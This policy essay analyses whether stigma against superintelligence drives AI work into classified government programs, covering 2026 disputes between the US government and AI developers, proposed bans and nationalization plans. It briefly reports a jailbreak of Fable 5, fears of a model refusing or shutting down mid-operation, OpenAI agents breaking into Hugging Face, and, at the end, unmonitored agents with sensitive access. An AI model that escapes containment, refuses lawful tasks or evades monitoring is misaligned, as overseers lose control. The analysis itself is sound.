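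Two courts have disagreed about the government's motive. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that in August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The majority also thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing what the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US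 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

This was a contract dispute about morals. Nobody at Anthropic refused to build more capable AI, and officials weren't reacting to a taboo on superintelligence. Still, the dispute shows what officials may do when a developer has moral objections. They threatened to compel the company, punished it, and bought from a competitor. If stigma ever led a company to tell the Pentagon that it wouldn't build superintelligence, officials would have the same options. Buying from a competitor was the quickest option in this dispute, as it was when Google left Project Maven.

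### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. The company said the model outperformed people at some hacking tasks and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the government defend against the risks.

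The Cairo Review argues that the company conceded the main premise of state control by making this decision. A company that says some capabilities are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch invites the question of why it should decide who gets them. The essay probably overstates this point, since chemical companies also refuse some customers and aren't nationalized for it. But the White House would probably have taken less interest in a model whose new capabilities weren't dangerous.

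By early June the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos. On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had embedded engineers with the agency to deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The Cairo Review describes the work more cautiously, as looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks, "presumably" to prepare for such operations. On the same day as the Financial Times report, Anthropic published an essay on the danger that AI would soon design its own successors. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, notes the awkward timing in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, and reads the essay as a call for a worldwide pause.

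The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier. Evidently the model's capabilities mattered more to both sides than their objections to each other. Anthropic also did classified work despite its worries about runaway AI, so a company can share some of the campaign's fears and still help the state.

The administration then wrote rules for getting early access to such models. It withdrew one draft of an executive order in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. The order rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary arrangement in which frontier developers give the government access for 30 days before release, and officials run classified tests under confidentiality protections. Ball criticized this program in June for leaving the public uninformed, and the classification also limits what outside reviewers can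 learn.

The Cairo Review attributes the order to the risks that Mythos raised. It also mentions a small sign of officials' unease. The Commerce Department put up a web page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the voluntary model testing run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but soon took the page down.

### Fable 5 and the approval of customers

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards that the company thought made it suitable for the public. The government soon directed Anthropic to restrict access. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), but according to the Cairo Review they gave the company no evidence or specifics. Amazon's cloud computing business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.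 The restrictions turned out to be temporary.

Hahn, writing later in June, describes a government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. If this was the same measure, as seems likely, the jailbreak can't fully explain it, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The Cairo Review considers whether officials had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but thinks this is unlikely to have been the main reason. At the least, someone in the government was concerned about foreigners' access when choosing the remedy.

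The essay's larger point about Fable 5 is that nobody knew who had the authority to decide. Officials, intelligence agencies, a cloud provider and the developer seem to have improvised. Disputes like this tend to give the government new powers, because later officials want a clearer procedure.

In July the administration began deciding which organizations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen their own partners. The White House called participation in its program, Gold Eagle, "voluntary", but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

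The trigger for the July decisions is less clear than the triggers for the earlier steps. The most natural explanation is the models' hacking ability, because Mythos was on the list and Anthropic had restricted it for that reason. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also became public that month and probably added to the concern. But it exposed poor containment inside a developer, which control over the customer list doesn't fix.

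### Official enthusiasm in the fall

By September, the campaign against superintelligence had bills before Congress and Parliament. On 22 September, one day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their proposed ban, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." According to Roll Call, he added that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, and he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump uses the word "superintelligence" loosely, but nearly a year of condemnation had not made him embarrassed to say he wanted the most powerful AI available.

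A week or so later Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal policy, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the head of the government's personnel office.

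Public opinion may have had some influence, since the task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, as politicians do when voters are worried. But public concern wouldn't explain why an intelligence official, Clayton, is in charge. Axios journalist Jim VandeHei thinks the appointment almost certainly reflected the National Security Agency's hidden role in AI safety, since Clayton oversees that agency.

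### The request to pause cryptography research

That hidden role became public in December. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

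Accounts differ on when the NSA asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the New York Times' report of 3 December that the agency had made the request weeks earlier. The agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, puts the order in the week before his article, but also reports that Anthropic had paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November. The earlier date fits those pauses better. VandeHei says it's unclear whether all the companies complied.

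In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks. The statement mentions neither a request nor a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite objection to what the agency reportedly wanted, though the companies could still have agreed to it for a while.

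According to Wheatley, who summarizes a Reuters report, the agency is considering rules that would require researchers to hold security clearances for this work and would let it see new discoveries first. Experts doubt this is practical. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign and could lose access to their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, described the plan as nationalizing research and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

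This cryptography work is the closest that any frontier AI research in 2026 has come to the displacement that critics describe. Private researchers made discoveries, and a secretive agency tried to halt the work or bring it under its supervision. The agency may next decide who is allowed to do it. The Atomic Energy Commission did much the same in the 1960s, when it asked four companies to stop their enrichment research. But cryptography is a narrow field, not superintelligence, and nobody had been campaigning to stigmatize it. The agency acted because the models were getting good at cryptography.

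### Sorting the triggers

| When (2026) | What the government did | Main trigger | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | Threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and labelled it a supply chain risk | Contract dispute | Hostility to Anthropic's public views on AI safety, in one judge's opinion |
| By June | Used Mythos at the National Security Agency | Model capability | Rivalry with China |
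| June | Created voluntary early access with classified testing | Model capability | Rivalry with China |
| June | Restricted access to Fable 5 | Security flaw | Model capability, concern about foreign users |
| July | Took over decisions on who may use restricted models | Probably model capability | The Fable 5 dispute |
| October | Put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy | Rivalry with China and model capability | Public worry |
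| By November | Asked companies to pause cryptography research | Model capability | Fear of Chinese theft |

The categories overlap. A jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered only because the model could do serious damage, and a model's hacking ability matters more to an agency that has Chinese networks to break into. One way to separate the causes is to imagine removing each in turn. If Mythos had been no better at hacking than the models of 2024, most of the steps from June onward would probably not have happened. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", the February ultimatum would have had no purpose. If the Future of Life Institute had never published its statement, it's hard to name a row that would disappear. The best candidate is the October task force, but the statement's absence would more likely have changed whom it consults than whether it exists.

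The administration's treatment of other industries supports this. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reported that during the same period the government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Trump also told defense contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, and by June he was talking about public stakes in AI companies too. The administration took a stake in rare earths for strategic reasons although nobody had stigmatized them, so stigma isn't needed to explain its interest in AI.

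### What a case caused by stigma would look like

Condemnation of superintelligence and government control over AI companies grew in the same months, but better models would produce both even if neither affected the other. A system that can break into thousands of computers frightens members of the public, who sign statements against superintelligence, and it interests the National Security Agency, which summons the engineers who built it.

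A convincing case that stigma drove superintelligence development into classified government programs would need more than timing. Suppose that in 2027 a developer's best researchers resign because their friends are ashamed of them, and its bank refuses to finance the next data center because of the same stigma. The Pentagon then takes over the lease and hires the remaining staff under a classified contract. Internal documents show that officials acted because the company was failing, and a rival that was not stigmatized stays in private hands. In this scenario, stigma first shrinks private work, and the government then acquires what the company can no longer keep.

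Almost none of this describes 2026. The campaign hadn't left the companies short of money or customers. Hahn notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before its June essay, which a business doesn't do when investors are deserting it. Anthropic lost billions because of the Pentagon's designation, not public disgust. The government's interest in the companies grew as they succeeded.

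Stigma could also push development into classified programs by leading to a ban that exempts them, as it did with Total Information Awareness, but no ban on superintelligence has passed yet.

The third possibility is that officials hid their programs out of shame. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime" and says it isn't clear why officials keep it quiet. They may want to avoid causing panic or showing hackers where the weaknesses are. They may also be embarrassed, but about regulating AI rather than building it, which is the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. A president who promises to encourage AI and mocks schemes to control it would look inconsistent if people learned that his own agencies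 were holding models back. This fits rather well with Poznansky's theory that leaders hide actions that would expose them as hypocrites.

Campaigners may have indirectly helped draw the government in. The Cairo Review argues that the more often prominent people compare AI to nuclear weapons, the stronger the case for putting it under state control too. It mostly blames the heads of AI companies, especially Amodei, who combines warnings about catastrophe with the argument that democracies must stay ahead of their rivals. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling AI chips, rejects the comparison. He has said that he recommends his chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

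The argument is plausible, and it would apply to campaigners who say that superintelligence could kill everyone. But it depends on alarm rather than stigma. Officials who hear that a technology is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon may want to control it, whereas hearing that building it is disgraceful gives them a reason to stay away. The present campaign sends both messages, and an agency can act on the first and ignore the second. The campaign was also only one of many sources officials heard from. The companies were privately telling the National Security Agency what their models could do, which must have alarmed officials more than any petition.

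### State steering in China

The Chinese government has also drawn closer to its AI companies without seizing them. An essay in the Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials can influence a private developer through model registration, data rules, security reviews, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so they have less need to own it. The leading companies also depend on talented young engineers, open research and commercial competition, and a takeover might drive those engineers away. The author expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a serious accident occurred, war over Taiwan threatened, American companies crossed a dangerous threshold first, or Chinese developers moved their computing beyond the state's reach. Even then, he expects tighter licensing and compulsory access before formal seizure.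 He finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, and contrasts this with Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency. Chinese analysts have already taken those engineers as proof that Washington won't let private companies' scruples stop it. Each government could therefore tighten control over its AI companies because it misreads how tightly the other controls its own, even without stigma in either country.

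### A forecast without a number

The Cairo Review essay, written soon after the Fable 5 restriction, also argues that the United States "is not close to formal nationalization today" but that soft nationalization is already underway. It predicts that the companies will stay privately owned but come to resemble defense contractors, with clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. The essay gives no probabilities and no deadline beyond a reference to the late 2020s, so its forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

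Its account of the stages is easier to check. In this account, the government first gets to see the companies' work, then imposes conditions on training and release, and then sets up classified development inside or alongside the companies. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or there is a crisis. The July decisions on customers fit the second stage. Clearance rules for cryptography research would belong to the third, and the agency was considering them within about six months of the events in the essay.

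The essay lists four things that could draw the US government further into frontier AI: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Public condemnation of superintelligence isn't among them. The closest thing the author mentions is a revolt by a company's employees against defense work, which he expects would lead officials to look for legal ways to get what they wanted anyway.

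## What proposed bans and nationalization plans say about government programs

A ban on superintelligence could by itself push development into government programs if it applied to companies but not to government agencies. Some plans for public ownership would create a government program, while others would only give the Treasury some shares.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It no longer includes systems that only match human performance, but it is still broader than a definition limited to AI that *far* exceeds the best humans. The bill also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment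 of humanity, whatever else it can do.

The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in a critical November article that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of the six characteristics listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and hacking into computers. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models automate research and hack, so Reason seems right that the bill would outlaw models that companies already have.

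The bill would separately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (a measure of total computing used). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reported.

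People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so researchers who worked close to the legal limit would risk prosecution even if they didn't mean to cross it.

Almost all of this concerns companies. The Sanders and Casar summary doesn't mention federal agencies, government contractors or a national-security waiver. Congress exempted intelligence work when it ended Total Information Awareness, but the military wouldn't need a similar exemption here because the proposed law doesn't cover it. The lack of a waiver therefore doesn't mean that military work would be restricted.

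### Whether a "person" can be a government agency

American courts presume that "person" in a federal law doesn't include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The Postal Service wanted the Patent Office to cancel a company's patent on a way of handling undeliverable mail, and the law allowed "a person who is not the owner of a patent" to ask for that. The Court held, six to three, that the Postal Service wasn't a person. Courts set the presumption aside only if the law's text or context shows that Congress meant to include the government.

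According to Reason, the core prohibition in S. 5493 is that "no person" may carry out the listed activities. If "person" keeps its ordinary legal meaning in the bill, a court following *Return Mail* would probably start from the view that the ban does not apply to the Pentagon or the National Security Agency. The sponsors could prevent this by defining "person" to include federal agencies.

However, *Return Mail* was about who may use a legal procedure. The government lost an older case about a prohibition, *Nardone v. United States* (1937). Federal agents had tapped liquor smugglers' telephones, although the Communications Act said that "no person" may intercept a call and divulge it. The Supreme Court held that this included federal agents. It said that the presumption that "person" excludes the government mainly protects the government from losing an established right, or prevents absurd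 results such as a speed limit that binds a police officer chasing a criminal. A government lawyer would answer that national defense is one of the most established government powers. An opponent could reply that no government has ever built superintelligence, so a ban would not take away an established right.

The sponsors' summary says "no person or entity", and "entity" is more likely than "person" to cover government agencies. Congress has used it that way in the federal law on chemical weapons, which refers to "a department, agency, or other entity of the United States". But the summary also says that entities that break the law will suffer the corporate death penalty. That penalty suggests the sponsors were thinking of companies, since an agency like the Air Force has no corporate charter to revoke.

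The National Security Agency uses Mythos, and hacking into computers is one of the listed precursor traits. If S. 5493 binds federal agencies, the agency would be breaking the law merely by possessing the model, and it would have to give up one of its newest weapons. If the sponsors intended that, they would probably have said so, since it would be among the bill's most important effects. Their silence is weak evidence that they either didn't intend it or hadn't thought about it.

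If courts read the ban as covering companies but not agencies, the pause would have the same gap, and only government agencies could legally train a model above the threshold while the pause lasted. The president would also have some control over its length, because it ends when the new department is fully staffed, and the president nominates the department's leaders. An administration that wanted the government to remain the only legal developer of such models could prolong the pause by filling the posts slowly.

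### Contractors

The government would still have a practical problem, because it buys frontier AI from companies, which count as persons under any definition. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a marketing firm that had sent unwanted text messages to recruit for the Navy. Everyone agreed that the law against such messages didn't apply to the Navy itself, but the Court let the case against the firm proceed because contractors don't automatically share the government's immunity. The firm had allegedly ignored the Navy's instructions, so a contractor that did exactly what an agency asked would have a better defense. Even so, a chief executive facing 20 years in prison would want stronger protection than that.

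A ban that bound contractors but not agencies would stop the most likely kind of classified program, in which a frontier developer works under contract on its own premises. The only legal kind would be one in which civil servants and soldiers build the system themselves, so the work could continue only if the people and the chips moved into the government. Such a program would be much harder to carry out than one that used contractors. The Department of Energy owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, but even those are run by private contractors.

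Officials who wanted a program would presumably ask Congress to exempt their contractors, and the ban's sponsors might have to trade an exemption for votes. Casar already seems to be looking for a bill that can pass. According to Reason, he told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Republicans who worry about China seem likely to ask how such a bill would affect the Pentagon. A short bill that copied the words "no person" could leave that unclear and let both sides claim to have won.

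### How a law can bind the government

The chemical weapons law shows that Congress can write a prohibition that covers agencies. It forbids people to develop, make or possess such weapons, but lets federal agencies possess them "pending destruction of the weapon". It gives agencies no similar permission to develop new ones. A similar exception would suit S. 5493 because, according to the Sanders and Casar summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its staff might have to take custody of a system to destroy it, and a narrow exception would let them do that without letting them build another.

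Another approach is to name the agency. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that limits how the Defense Department may use AI. It forbids AI control of nuclear launches, restricts the use of AI to monitor people inside the United States, and prohibits autonomous lethal force unless the secretary of defense personally signs a written waiver. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) criticizes the bill's disclosure rules, which require the Pentagon to give unclassified notice within five days but let it put the important details in a classified annex. The bill clearly binds the military. A vaguer bill could leave the question of what the military may do in an emergency until someone goes to court, but the author of a bill that mentions the military has to answer it in the text, usually with a waiver.

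The history of wiretapping suggests that even clear wording may not be enough to bind the government. After *Nardone*, the Justice Department decided that the law prohibited only intercepting a call *and* divulging it outside the government. Relying on that interpretation, President Roosevelt secretly authorized wiretaps for national security in 1940. Congress tried again in 1978, making it a crime for anyone acting "under color of law" (with official authority) to conduct electronic surveillance outside the procedures of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to bypass those procedures, and government lawyers defended this in classified opinions. The public learned of the program from the *New York Times* four years later.

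Government agencies could still develop superintelligence under a ban that names them, but they would have to break the law or invent a strained reading of it. Either would give a reluctant official a reason to refuse or leak, which the official would not have if the ban didn't cover agencies.

### Present nuclear law as a model

The sponsors compare their maximum sentence of 20 years to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years in prison for illegally making or possessing an atomic weapon, but a separate law sets the same 20-year maximum for helping a terrorist group's nuclear program.

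American law makes it a serious crime to build a private nuclear weapon, but it also authorizes a public arsenal of several thousand warheads. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids any person to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon "except as provided in" Section 91. Section 91 lets one agency, now the Department of Energy, research and produce atomic weapons if the president gives express consent at least once a year. The ban also covers every other government agency, because the Act defines them as persons, as the 1946 Act did.

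S. 5493 resembles the first half but, according to its sponsors' summary, not the second, because it neither names nor funds an official builder. The new department would license companies, test their systems and remove dangerous abilities from them. It could do all of this without training a superintelligence of its own. So the bill, as its sponsors describe it, wouldn't create the official monopoly that Ball fears. At worst, it would fail to stop a government program that some other law had funded.

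The bill's foreign policy provisions also suggest opposition to an American government superintelligence program. The new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the summary calls for allied coordination and export controls to prevent its development "anywhere in the world". Taken literally, that includes US government laboratories. But a future administration could read the phrase as applying only to other countries, much as the United States opposes the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping its own. Foreign governments would surely notice if the ban exempted American agencies, and China would have little reason to accept a promise that applied only to companies.

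### The British bill and the European Union's AI Act

British law has a presumption much like the American one. An Act of Parliament doesn't bind the Crown, which includes ministers and their departments, unless it says so or necessarily implies it. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court considered a prisoner's complaint that staff and inmates were ignoring the ban on smoking in indoor workplaces. It decided in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* that the ban didn't bind the Crown, so it didn't apply in state-run prisons. A ban on superintelligence could easily leave out the Ministry of Defence in the same way.

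Alex Sobel's bill would need an express clause to bind the Crown. His supporters could copy the one in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which lets a court declare the Crown's conduct unlawful and makes individual officials liable to prosecution like anyone else, although the Crown itself can't commit a crime under the Act. Such a clause would make the bill match Sobel's argument, which is about governments as much as companies.

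The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so the exclusion covers contractors as well as armies. It exists mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act doesn't ban superintelligence, so there is no banned work that could move into military programs to use the exclusion. It does put extra safety duties on the largest general-purpose models, and it presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 operations. S. 5493 uses the same number to decide which systems to pause.

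The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's military exclusion does much to limit displacement in Europe. A developer that sells the same system to an army and to the public must still follow the Act in its civilian business. To escape the Act entirely, it would have to give up its civilian customers, which makes no sense while complying costs less than losing them. If an outright ban forbade a company to sell superintelligence to civilians, the company would have no civilian sales to lose, and an exclusively military system would be the only kind it could build. The same exclusion would therefore be much more dangerous in a ban than in the AI Act.

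### Treaties that would cover governments

A treaty can bind governments and still exempt their security agencies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defense and doesn't require its members to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft agreement in 2025 that goes much further. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5493. Members would have to move all but small groups of advanced chips into monitored facilities. The limits would apply to governments as well as companies, and members would check on one another through intelligence gathering, inspections and protections for whistleblowers. The draft therefore addresses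 displacement directly, but it requires very intrusive monitoring. Military data centers would be the hardest to inspect, and a treaty that exempted them would not cover the programs that critics worry about.

Other people who fear superintelligence have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would impose a moratorium on development by everyone else. The proposal calls the consortium "highly secure", because anyone who stole its work could start a rival.

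This is close to what Ball said a conditional prohibition would lead to, except that the official monopoly would belong to many countries. Ball didn't invent the idea, because at least one leading campaigner had already proposed a ban on private development together with a secure public laboratory, three years before Parliament saw Sobel's bill. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, the group that drafted the bill. ControlAI now campaigns for nobody to build superintelligence, and Miotti's earlier proposal doesn't make the bill a secret plan for a world laboratory.

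### Plans for a government project

The best-known forecast of a classified program, which has nothing to do with stigma, comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted in June 2024 that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would join more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wrote, "Somewhere in a SCIF, the endgame will be on", referring to a government-approved room for handling classified information.

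Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence development to move into a classified government program. He thought that companies couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would matter too much militarily for any government to leave it with a startup. He also thought this was the right outcome, and compared letting companies build superintelligence to developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". His prediction, the most detailed of its kind, assumes that the companies are highly successful, and he made it when hardly anyone was trying to stigmatize them. If he is right, a classified program is to be expected even without stigma. His deadline is still a year or two away. So far, events look more like the early stages he described, with closer ties between companies and government and worries about theft, than like the secure desert site he predicted.

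In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI better than the sharpest human minds at every task, so in effect superintelligence. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give AI projects the highest priority for scarce supplies. Despite the program's name, the recommendation didn't call for secrecy or government ownership, though a Pentagon contract might well become classified later.

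Congress has also considered having the Pentagon study AGI first. A 2025 bill by Senator Mike Rounds would create a Defense Department committee to examine progress toward AGI, its military uses and what America's rivals are doing. The committee would report unclassified findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its authority would end that December (Congress.wiki, 2025). It would not be a development program, but it would be a likely place for someone to propose one.

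### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have gone furthest toward putting nationalization into legislation. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, U.S. Senate, 2025), would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangerous behavior. The department would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

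This falls well short of an order to nationalize any company, because officials would only write down options and Congress would have to act on them. The phrase "prevent or manage" also leaves open whether a government that took over a company would shut its work down or finish it. The two outcomes have very different implications for displacement. A government might buy a superintelligence project to close it, as it might buy a dangerous factory, and the public could then see it being shut down.

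The testing rules may matter more than the mention of nationalization. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers must hand over whatever the department asks for, including code, training data, model weights and architecture details. A developer that deploys a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is not much for a frontier developer, but the bill sets no upper limit.

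Moving superintelligence development into classified government programs would require transferring model weights to the government, and S. 2938 would require that transfer before any decision to nationalize. The weights would go to the Department of Energy, which also owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, with their large computers and thousands of employees with clearances. The bill's purpose is safety testing, and testers do need access to the models. But if a future president wanted a classified program, the department would already have copies of every frontier model above the bill's threshold, along with instructions for making more.

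### Public stakes and soft nationalization

Governments can also own part of a company and leave its managers in charge. Trump talked about public stakes in AI companies after his administration acquired about a tenth of Intel in 2025. Bernie Sanders, who disagrees with Trump on most issues, supported the Intel deal because he thinks taxpayers who subsidize a company should share its profits. He had pushed for something similar in 2022, when Congress was debating subsidies for chipmakers.

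A stake like the government's in Intel gives the public a financial interest in the company but very little knowledge or control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special rights to information. If the government took the same kind of stake in a frontier developer, outsiders would learn nothing new about its models, and the company could keep building whatever it wanted.

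The larger danger is that ownership would weaken the government's will to stop the work. China's government owns the world's largest cigarette maker, and the agency that regulates tobacco is essentially the same organization. It has been reluctant to discourage smoking. If a tenth of OpenAI's profits went to the Treasury, members of Congress would have to weigh a ban on superintelligence against the lost revenue. Public stakes could therefore undermine the ban Sanders wants, even though he supports both largely because he doesn't want a few rich men to own the future.

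Researchers at Convergence Analysis, a think tank, argued in 2024 that the US government would pursue gradual, soft nationalization, mostly through existing laws and contracts, rather than seize the companies or start a grand project. Aschenbrenner also doubted that the government would literally confiscate the companies, but he expected a single project. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the government's control over who may use restricted models both fit the gradual forecast better.

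Of the forms nationalization could take, soft nationalization would be the hardest for outsiders to tell when it had happened, because it needs no debate in Congress and no announcement. A nationalization act involves a vote and a price, but a contract amendment might move a research team into a secure building without either, and the company would keep its name.

### The case for public laboratories, and its critics

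Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the government to build AI so that a few corporations don't own it, whereas Aschenbrenner's aim is to keep the technology from China. Since 2023, Schneier and Sanders have argued for "public AI", which public institutions, possibly national laboratories, would develop under democratic control. The public would have a say in what the models were for and could see how they worked.

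Whether government research is secret depends much more on its purpose than on who owns the lab. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training methods and data sources are all open. It is far weaker than the best commercial models, but the public knows more about how it was made than about how any of them were. The US Department of Energy also owns both Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons in secret, and Lawrence Berkeley, which does no classified research.

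It is much less certain that a public *superintelligence* laboratory could stay open. Apertus can be open partly because nobody is afraid of it. If a national laboratory produced a model that could hack as well as Mythos, security officials would ask for restrictions to stop anyone from downloading the weights, and a democratic government would probably agree. Schneier and Nathan Sanders's proposal works best for useful, ordinary AI and less well as systems become more dangerous.

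Free-market critics doubt that public control would stay democratic. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, has long argued that attempts to put advanced AI under government or global control would reduce competition and require intrusive surveillance of everyone else's computing. He thinks they would also create the concentration of power that their supporters fear. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, has said that the future he worries about looks less like *The Terminator* than like George Orwell's *1984*, with governments using AI to monitor and control people.

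Both objections apply more strongly to an official monopoly than to a public laboratory that competes with companies. Apertus, for example, hasn't given the Swiss government any power over its citizens. The objections also have little bearing on a ban that binds the state too, since a government can't use a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Thierer's point about surveillance still applies to such a ban, because inspectors would have to watch large data centers closely. Sacks's fear doesn't require public ownership, because a government that can compel a private company to serve it, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic, gets much of the same power.

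People who condemn AI companies want different things. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public institutions to build AI, and Miotti and his coauthors wanted an international monopoly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers want every government to stop building it too. A voter who dislikes Sam Altman could support any of these proposals.

If a company trained a superintelligence, officials would supervise the destruction of its weights under S. 5493, according to the bill's sponsors, while under S. 2938 the Department of Energy could demand a copy of them.

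## What outsiders could still see if development were classified

How much the public would lose if superintelligence moved into a classified program depends on what the public can see now, which comes mostly from the companies. A frontier developer that releases a model usually publishes a system card describing what the model can do, how it misbehaved in tests and what safeguards it has. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover models it keeps for its own staff. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argued that catastrophic harm from its models was unlikely, listed weaknesses in its own argument and admitted mistakes. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several of these mistakes, including a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behavior and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

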